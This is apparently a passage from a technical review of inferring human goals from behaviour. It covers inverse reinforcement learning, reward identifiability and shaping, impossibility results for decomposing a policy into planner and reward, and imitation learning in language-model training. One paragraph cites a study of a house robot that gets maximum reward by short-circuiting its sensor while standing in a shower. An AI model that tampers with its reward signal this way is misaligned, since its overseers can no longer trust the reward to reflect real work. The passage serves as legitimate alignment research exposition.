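# Human goals and machines: whether goals can be inferred from behaviour, how complex and fragile they are, and whether an AI can imitate a person

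## Goals, behaviour and imitation: the ideas needed

Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with what people value. Nobody has written down what people value in a form that a computer could use, so many researchers have turned to human behaviour instead. A machine might observe what people do, infer their goals and pursue them, or it might learn to imitate people. Both approaches depend on how behaviour relates to goals, and that relation is loose even in ordinary cases.

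A person on a diet who accepts a slice of cake at a friend's house may like cake more than they care about the diet, or they may care more about the diet and have given in to temptation. They may also wrongly believe that the friend bakes without sugar, want to avoid offending the host, or have reached for the plate without thinking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) discusses a similar case. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there. Her behaviour is hard to explain if she wanted donuts all along, since another branch of the same store was nearer to where she started, but it is also hard to explain if she wanted to eat at the café. The paper also mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict very well when this person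 will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

Suppose a household robot does the dieter's shopping. Depending on which reading is right, it should buy more cake, stop buying cake, or tell the dieter about the sugar. It should not start wanting cake itself under any of the readings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point with a robot that learns from a person's morning routine that the person wants coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee". The paper proposes a two-player game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach.

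A machine built to copy the dieter only has to accept cake about as often as the dieter would, which it can do without inferring the dieter's reasons.

### States, actions and rewards

Most formal work models such cases as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making repeated choices under uncertainty. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard ingredients in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning. A set of states describes the possible situations at any one moment (cake on the table, three weeks into the diet, hungry), and a set of actions lists the choices (take the slice, decline it). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. After one slice, for example, there might be a 20% chance that the diet has collapsed by Friday. "Markov" means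 that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of future rewards. At 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 that arrives in thirty days counts for about 0.4 today.

The remaining idea is the reward function, which gives each state and action a number for how much the agent wants it. Economists call it a utility function. For chess it is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function a programmer should write.

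A policy is a complete description of what an agent does, giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r$ is the reward function. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that a machine uses to find a high-value policy by trial and error, given rewards that somebody has supplied.

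To measure how badly a policy serves a given reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use regret, the gap between the best attainable value and the value the policy actually gets:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

Ignoring discounting, suppose the slice is worth 5 to the dieter and keeping to the diet is worth 8. Taking the slice then has a regret of 3. If the observer has these values reversed, and the slice is actually worth 8 and the diet 5, taking the slice has no regret, and a robot that hides the cake causes a regret of 3.

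### From goals to behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a reward function produces behaviour only through a planner, which is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function that together yield the observed policy are a decomposition of that policy. An observer sees at most the policy and has to guess both the planner and the reward function.

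The simplest planner is perfect rationality, which always returns the policy with the highest value. Real people plainly do not behave like that, so the usual working assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe it as the most popular model of random choice in this line of work. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter $\beta$:

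$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that the person chooses the best action approaches 1. If declining the slice has a value of 8 and taking it has a value of 5, the dieter takes it about 5% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 35% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$.

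Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the choice looks random because the observer can't see the person's momentary preferences. Machine learning research often treats the randomness as error. The same formula can therefore describe the dieter's occasional slice as a mistake or as a good decision made for a hidden reason.

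The formula is convenient because an observer can run it backwards. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals $\beta$ times the difference in value, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate relative values from the frequencies. But the formula also implies that whichever option a person picks more often must be the one they value more. If the dieter takes the slice on 73% of evenings, then at $\beta = 1$ the cake must be worth one point more to them than the diet.

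Evans and colleagues describe a planner for which this inference fails, one that uses hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its size. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes. Suppose the dieter has this planner and the original values, but the 8 points for the diet arrive a day later than the 5 points for the cake. A week ahead, the cake counts for 5/8, about 0.63, and the diet for 8/9, about 0.89, so the dieter plans to decline. At the table, the cake counts for 5 and the diet for 4, so the dieter now prefers the cake. With noise at $\beta = 1$, this dieter takes the slice on 73% of evenings, as often as the person who really does prefer cake by one point, even though a robot that hid the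 cake would help the dieter and harm the other person.

Further observation can help, since the reluctant dieter may ask the host in advance not to bake. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can never determine the planner and the reward function together. Hyperbolic discounting is also only one alternative to a rational planner. Chan and colleagues model others by altering one term at a time in the equation that a rational planner solves. Their models include people who look only a few steps ahead, overestimate their control over chance events, expect good outcomes too often, or weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an adequate model would also have to include people's reasons for acting and the concepts they use to evaluate their options.

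### The length of a description

When many decompositions fit the same behaviour, an obvious idea is to prefer the simplest, which requires a measure of simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The scoring rule of chess can be written as a short program. A reward function covering everything the dieter cares about would have to include health, pleasure, the host's feelings and much else, and people disagree about how long the shortest program for it would be.

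A known weakness of this measure is that it depends on the programming language. An object's complexity in any two languages differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which a single character encodes any chosen object. Claims about complexity therefore depend on using a "reasonable" language, and how to define one is a long-standing open problem.

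### Two routes from human behaviour to machine behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The machine then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to pursue the estimated reward function. The alternative is imitation learning, in which the machine, or imitator, learns to act as a demonstrator would. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the programmer collects pairs of states and actions and trains a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train a network to label photographs.

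Researchers who favour inference mostly do so because a goal can carry over to new situations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a reward can in principle transfer to conditions the machine has never encountered, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the conditions of its training. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even slight changes in the environment will probably make a copied policy unusable. If the dieter's friends switch from cake to ice cream, a record of responses to cake is of little help, but a reward function that includes health and pleasure still applies. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but a robot trained afresh on an inferred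 reward learned to crawl.

Economists have the same preference for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence of how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust also describe, estimated what car owners want and used that to compute how they would act under tax rates Denmark had never had.

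Inferring a person's goal can also allow a machine to outperform that person. A machine that copies a chess player will play about as well as the player, but one that works out that the player is trying to win can train until it plays better. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that a machine will outperform its demonstrator if, roughly, its errors in inferring the reward and in optimising it are small enough compared with how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance.

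Copying has a different appeal, since nobody has to state the goal or even assume that there is one. Rawat and Rust note that copying doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator's actions are optimal. It needs enough examples and a way to fit a model to them. This helps considerably with a task like scrambling an egg, where the hard part is writing the reward function. However, the copy also reproduces whatever the demonstrator does badly.

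### How developers train a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through versions of both routes in turn. Much of the recent evidence comes from these models, so it matters which stage a piece of evidence concerns.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each training step adjusts the network to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. In the vocabulary above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the writers are the demonstrators, and the network is a policy. The resulting network, called a base model, continues a text the way such texts tend to continue. Given a diet diary, it may well produce the entry about the cake. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*,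 which sets out the company's intentions for its model Claude, cites the role of human text in training as a reason to expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

In the second stage developers use reinforcement learning, and so they need a reward. The usual way to get one is to show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model or preference model, to these choices. They typically assume noisy rationality in its two-option form, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

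$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and they look for the scores $r$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It amounts to inferring a goal from choices between texts and then pursuing the inferred goal.

Developers can do without the human judges. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes a method, called constitutional AI, in which the model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A separate model trained on the same principles then judges between pairs of answers. In an earlier post, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic presented this as a way of giving a model explicit values rather than values determined implicitly by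 large-scale human feedback. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests, where the reward has little to do with anyone's preferences.

An experiment on a base model is therefore fairly direct evidence about imitation. An experiment on a finished chatbot is harder to interpret. If the chatbot declines the cake, it may have learned this from people who decline cake, or from judges who preferred answers that showed restraint.

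### The questions and the evidence

Researchers ask three main questions. Can a machine work out what people want from what they do? How much information do human values contain, and how much is lost if a machine gets them slightly wrong? Could an AI avoid these problems by copying human conduct, and what would that require and risk? The second question involves two separate claims. Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have no short description. Fragility of value is the thesis that leaving out or distorting one part of them can destroy most of the value of the outcome.

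Theorems bear on the questions about inference and imitation. They hold whenever their assumptions do, so we need to check whether people and machines meet those assumptions. The work on complexity and fragility consists mostly of informal arguments and small mathematical models, which can more easily show that a loss is possible than how likely it is.

In experiments on machines, the experimenter writes the true reward function and can compare the inferred one with it. Chan and colleagues simulated their irrational humans for this reason. Experimenters have no access to the true reward function of real subjects. If they asked subjects about it, they would have to interpret the answers using some assumption about the subjects' biases, which are what they are trying to study. Experiments and surveys on people can still show whether preferences are stable enough, and similar enough from one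 person to the next, for "what people want" to mean something definite. Deployed systems provide evidence from ordinary use on a larger scale than any laboratory can, but usually without a control group.

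## Theorems on inferring the goals of a rational agent

Economists studied what choices reveal about goals decades before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases instead of utility, because only purchases can be observed. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the basket they bought. This approach, known as revealed preference, leaves open which records of purchases are consistent with the shopper having a utility function.

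Sydney Afriat settled that in 1967. Suppose that a cake costs £1 and a bag of fruit £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one cake and two bags of fruit. They could have had two cakes and one bag of fruit for £4. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £5 on two cakes and one bag of fruit, although one cake and two bags would have cost £4. The shopper has now ranked each basket above the other, so no utility function fits, provided that they always have some use for extra money. Afriat proved that cycles of this kind, of whatever length, are the only obstacle. An equivalent test looks for a utility $U_i$ and a positive value of money $m_i$ for each purchase $i$, such that every pair of purchases satisfies

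$$U_j \le U_i + m_i\, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the list of prices and $x_i$ the basket. In the example, $U_2$ would have to be at least $m_1$ below $U_1$, and $U_1$ at least $m_2$ below $U_2$, which is impossible.

Without the proviso about extra money, every record would pass, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything. A record that passes shows only that some utility function fits it, and usually many do. Experiments are needed to find out whether real shoppers pass.

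### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a single purchase, an action affects which choices come next. Behaviour therefore depends on both the immediate reward and the value of the state an action leads to. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards in this setting to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing the best policy is enough to recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function.

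Ng and Russell (2000) assumed a perfectly rational agent, finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state. A reward function explains a policy if the agent could never gain by departing from it, a condition that can be written as a list of linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, since it makes every action equally good, but so do many less trivial rewards. For example, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

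To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one. Rawat and Rust report a further objection from Ziebart and colleagues, that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so they shouldn't be required to beat every alternative.

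A world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and go, is enough to show the problem. Going always takes the agent to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for going from A to B and nothing otherwise. A perfectly rational agent moves back and forth forever, but it would do the same if the reward were 1,000, or if the rewarded trip were from B to A.

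### What a noisily rational agent reveals

An agent that sometimes errs is more informative than one that never does, because how often it makes an error depends on how much reward the error loses. Cao and colleagues use a version of noisy rationality in which the agent earns, on top of the reward, a bonus for keeping its choices random. The weight of this bonus, $\lambda$, corresponds to $1/\beta$. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' model, in which the agent has hidden momentary preferences, gives exactly the same choice probabilities. So no amount of behavioural data can show which of the two models is true.

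With $\lambda = 1$, the agent in the two-state world goes from A about 63% of the time and from B about 61% of the time. If the trip from B to A were rewarded instead, these percentages would swap, and with a reward of 1,000 the agent would hardly ever stay. The noisy agent's behaviour therefore rules out several rewards that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would not.

It doesn't rule out all of them. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance. For any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward function that makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v$ the agent's value function:

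$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

The observer learns $\pi$ by watching, but $v$ could be anything, so behaviour determines the reward only up to a function of the state. Counting shows the same thing, because $n$ states and $k$ actions give $nk$ unknown rewards but only $n(k-1)$ independent choice frequencies, which leaves $n$ numbers free. In the two-state world, the observer has two frequencies from which to find four rewards. Economists had found the same problem earlier, and Rawat and Rust cite Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

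Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi$, which fits any such behaviour perfectly. Under this reward, every state has the same value to the agent, so only the present step matters. Cao and colleagues remark that many inference methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

### Reward shaping

Any two rewards that fit the same noisily rational policy are related by the formula

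$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this kind of change in 1999, under the name of reward shaping, as a way to give a learning machine hints without altering what it ought to do. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state the result in both directions: every reward of this form produces the same behaviour, and every reward that produces the same behaviour has this form.

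To see why choices don't change, think of the potential as a deposit. At each step the agent pays $\Phi(s)$ for the state it is in and collects $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for the state it enters. One step later it has to pay $\Phi(s')$, which from today's standpoint counts for $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and exactly cancels what it collected. Over a whole path everything cancels except the first payment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

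The agent does not control where it starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

In the two-state world, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, go | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| A, stay | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

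The best policy under the reward in the last column is still to keep moving, even though that reward looks like the reward of an agent that loves reaching B and hates leaving it. Leaving B gives a reward of −10 and returning gives 10, so an agent that starts in B gets a total of about −5.26 if it keeps moving and −10 if it stays there forever. Under the true reward, the totals are about 4.74 and 0, so moving is better by the same amount.

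Now suppose that going from B succeeds only one time in ten, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. Under the true reward, trying carries no penalty and may lead to another rewarded trip, so the agent should keep trying. Doing so is worth about 0.83 at B, while staying is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, each attempt carries a penalty of 10 and usually fails, so continuing to try is worth about −83.5, while staying is worth −10. A machine that had inferred the shaped reward would therefore stay in B forever, and its regret there would be the full 0.83.

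The machine goes wrong because the figure of −10 for leaving B was calculated from the old odds, under which the agent was certain to arrive in A. With the new odds the shaping formula gives −1.9, and an agent with that reward would keep trying. Cao and colleagues note that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment if the reward is defined on whole transitions, so that the penalty depends on the state the agent reaches. This guarantee doesn't hold for a reward inferred only for states and actions.

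This weakens the usual case for inferring goals instead of copying behaviour. Although the true reward carries over to new conditions, another reward that fits the behaviour perfectly may not.

### Removing the ambiguity

Watching the agent in the changed world would expose the mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, it would try to leave B about 52% of the time under the true reward, but less than once in 2,000 occasions under the shaped reward.

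Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer knows the policies that the same reward produces in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors, and the environments differ in the right way, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which never affects choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method can fail. The ambiguity remains if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same result. Suppose the two-state world had a third state, C, and entering or leaving C worked the same way in both environments. Comparing the environments would determine the potentials of A and B relative to each other, but not the potential of C.

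According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an observer who can choose suitable environments can recover a perfectly rational agent's reward up to a constant and a change of scale, provided the reward depends only on the state. The scale remains unknown because the agent makes no errors whose frequency would reveal it. Rawat and Rust report that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments if the transition probabilities vary enough across environments, even when the observer can't determine the reward completely.

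These theorems assume that the observer knows the choice frequencies exactly. If attempts to leave B failed one time in a hundred instead of nine times in ten, the agent would try to leave B about 61% of the time under the true reward and 60% under the shaped one, and telling the two rewards apart would take thousands of observations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. But differences that hardly affect behaviour add little or nothing to their measure of error, so more data of the same kind won't remove an ambiguity like the one between the true and shaped rewards.

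Suitable pairs of environments can be hard to find when the agents are people. Denmark's car tax, for example, barely changed for decades, and two groups who live under different conditions may want different things.

A deadline can sometimes substitute for a second environment. With one step left and no reward afterwards, the agent chooses on immediate reward alone. Under the true reward it then leaves A 73% of the time and B half the time, whereas under the shaped reward it almost always leaves A and almost never leaves B. Extending work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward does not change over time, that the observer knows what the agent receives at the end, and that the agent's actions can distribute its time over the states in enough different ways.

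Economists more often remove the ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state. This supplies exactly the $n$ missing numbers. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers assume that stopping is worth zero, which seems reasonable in this case, and can then work out the value of continuing.

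A wrong anchor can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the two-state world, an observer who correctly assumes that staying is worth 0 in both states recovers the true reward. One who assumes that staying in B is worth −1 arrives at the shaped reward in the table, with errors of 9 and 10 in the other entries. Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observers could not tell from the data which of them was wrong. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which gives the observer more freedom in choosing an assumption but no way to check it.

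Shehab and colleagues instead prefer simple rewards. They allow the reward to change over time, which makes it even harder to identify because each time step adds its own unknown values. They give an efficient algorithm for finding a reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. Alternatively, they look for a reward built from as few features as possible. Either preference is sensible if the agent's goals are stable or simple, but the theorems guarantee only that the algorithm finds the simplest candidate, and the agent's actual goal may have been more complicated.

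An observer can also answer some questions without removing the ambiguity. Shaping changes the value of all policies equally, so van der Laan and colleagues can estimate how much better one policy would serve the agent than another without knowing which of the matching rewards is the true one. They use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities in place of the reward. This works as long as the environment stays the same.

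### Unknown beliefs and strategic opponents

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to lead to. The usual assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. The dieter who thinks the friend bakes without sugar violates this assumption. If beliefs are unknown as well, the two-state world has nine unknowns (four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor), and the observer still has only two frequencies.

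Recent work makes progress by holding some of these fixed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues took the reward as known, since a professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Even then, they had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that by observing experts who plan over different horizons, one can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. Inferring preferences and beliefs together seems to require outside knowledge of this sort.

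Other agents complicate the problem further. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a noisily rational follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the north and south of a reserve equally often. One poacher gains 4 from hunting in the north when the ranger is away and loses 2 when the ranger is there, an average of 1. Another gains 1 there whether or not the ranger is present. If hunting in the south is worth the same to both, they behave identically, however long the ranger watches. But if the ranger moves to the north permanently, the first poacher will tend to avoid the north and the second will carry on as before.

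Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who keeps to any single policy cannot guarantee better than even odds of finding a near-optimal one, however long it observes the responses. They instead have the leader vary its policy, choosing each time the one whose response should be most informative. The resulting loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of interactions, and they show that no method can improve on that rate in general. Varying the policy is easier for a ranger dealing with poachers than for an economist setting a national tax.

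### A known planner

In all these theorems, the observer knows the planner, the process that turns the agent's reward into behaviour. Cao and colleagues take the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the amount of noise as given, and assume that the agent is otherwise optimal. Fixing the amount of noise is only a convention, because the observer can't distinguish larger rewards from less noise. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the noise to 1 and measure rewards in those units. The assumption that the agent plans consistently and without bias matters far more, and it is false for people.

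An observer who applies the formulas with the wrong planner may see no sign of the mistake. A shopper who fails Afriat's test is not maximising any utility function of the kind Afriat considered. But the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that for every policy that gives each action some chance, there is a reward that fits it, even if the policy is that of a dieter who keeps giving in to temptation. Behaviour in a single environment therefore can't refute the hypothesis that an agent is noisily rational. A second environment makes the hypothesis testable, because there may be no reward that fits the agent's policies in both. The observer would then know that some assumption had failed, but not which part of the planner to change.

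## Theorems on inferring the goals of an agent whose rationality is unknown

An observer who doesn't know the planner could try to infer it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the most favourable case, in which the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer would learn nothing more by watching the person, but still has to split the policy $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

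Watching the agent in a second environment helps when the planner is known, because both environments give equations for the same unknown reward. If the planner can be anything, it can behave differently in each environment, so every new observation adds new unknowns.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy. For example, without the random noise, the dieter with hyperbolic discounting asks the host a week ahead not to bake, but takes the slice anyway at the table. Some planner turns a love of stamps into exactly this behaviour, so the claim that the dieter cares only about collecting stamps is consistent with everything the dieter does, even though it is absurd as psychology.

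### How much a robot can lose

A robot can't avoid this problem by choosing a policy that serves every candidate reward tolerably well, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that registers the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that knows only a person's policy is in the same position.

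The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a robot has to decide on each of ten evenings whether to hide the cake. One candidate reward gives 1 for each evening it hides the cake and 0 for each evening it doesn't, and the mirror image reverses these numbers. A robot that hides the cake on $h$ evenings has a regret of $10-h$ under one candidate and $h$ under the other. These add up to 10 whatever $h$ is, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the worst possible regret is only 10. In general, for any policy $\pi$,

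$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result. In its two-state example, the robot can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

These theorems bound the worst case. A robot with good reason to think one candidate is 99% likely could still do well on average. The usual reply to theorems of this type is that a preference for simple explanations could provide such a reason.

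### Four unwanted decompositions

Most people would interpret the dieter as weak-willed, valuing the diet at 8 and the cake at 5. Armstrong and Mindermann describe four other decompositions of the same policy.

| Planner | Reward | The person, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting ($p$) | Cake 5, diet 8 ($R$) | A dieter with a weak will |
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and simply acts this way |
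| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to ask the host not to bake, and wants to take the slice, each for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Would rather have done anything else, every time |
| $-p$: treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative | Cake −5, diet −8 ($-R$) | Dislikes cake, dislikes the diet more, and plans perversely |

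A robot that accepted the indifferent reading would have no reason to prefer any action. On the greedy reading the person never makes a mistake, so the robot has nothing to correct. On the anti-greedy reading everything the person does is a mistake, so the robot should stop whatever they are about to do. The remaining reading may be the most dangerous because it resembles real psychology. It assigns −5 to taking the slice now and −8 to keeping to the diet. The lapse at the table then counts as a good decision and the request to the host as the error, so a robot that accepted this reading would make sure there was cake every evening.

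Simplicity doesn't exclude these readings, because a short program can build each of them from any decomposition at all. The program first runs the planner on the reward, which gives the policy. To get the indifferent planner, it adds an instruction to ignore the input and run the policy. For the greedy pair it adds a reward that returns 1 if the policy picks the action in question and 0 otherwise, and a loop that searches for the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two further minus signs. Writing $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity and $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner,

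$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

for every decomposition $(p, R)$ of the policy, including the shortest, where $c$ is the length of the added code. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. A companion result says that the complexity of $(-p, -R)$ differs from that of $(p, R)$ by at most $c$.

Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which these additions take no more than some intuitively small $c$. The results depend heavily on this definition, but it is easy to meet, since each addition is a line or two in any ordinary language.

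Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity counts running time as well as length. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. A greedy planner would ordinarily have to run the policy once for every available action, but one that can read the reward's source code can recognise the added lines and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs as they stand, but one could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

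### What is proved and what is only argued

The theorems place the unwanted decompositions within $c$ of the shortest one, but they don't show that the sensible decomposition is any longer. Differences within $c$ can still matter, because each extra bit halves the probability under the standard simplicity prior. A difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy runs a hyperbolic planner on the values of cake and diet. Then the indifferent and greedy decompositions would have to contain that program plus the added lines, and a search for the simplest explanation would find the sensible one first.

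Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the shortest one. They state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally, because defining "sensible" precisely would come close to solving the whole problem. They argue, for example, that a sensible decomposition has to specify the exact size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the policy already contains the effects of these biases, so this argument doesn't show that the decomposition needs information beyond the policy.

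Their better argument is that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and individuals, and that one person may revise a judgement after hearing an argument. A decomposition would then include facts about whoever is judging that are not in the judged person's policy. It is unclear how much information this adds. Choosing one of a thousand equally sensible decompositions takes only ten bits, so the variation would have to affect many separate judgements to make a large difference. They also offer the weaker evidence that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

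The conjecture still seems plausible, mainly because the shortest description of human behaviour may not mention goals. It might describe how a brain develops and works, and extracting goals from that description would take additional code.

The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the sensible decomposition is the shortest and two minus signs add ten bits. The prior then favours the sensible reading by about a thousand to one, but in a language whose built-in search minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, it could favour the negated reading by as much. A physicist could also insert two cancelling minus signs into any law, but this doesn't undermine physics, because both versions make the same predictions and physicists use the law only to predict. The two readings of the dieter also make the same predictions, but the robot then discards the planner and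 acts on the reward alone, which has opposite signs in the two readings.

### How people manage it

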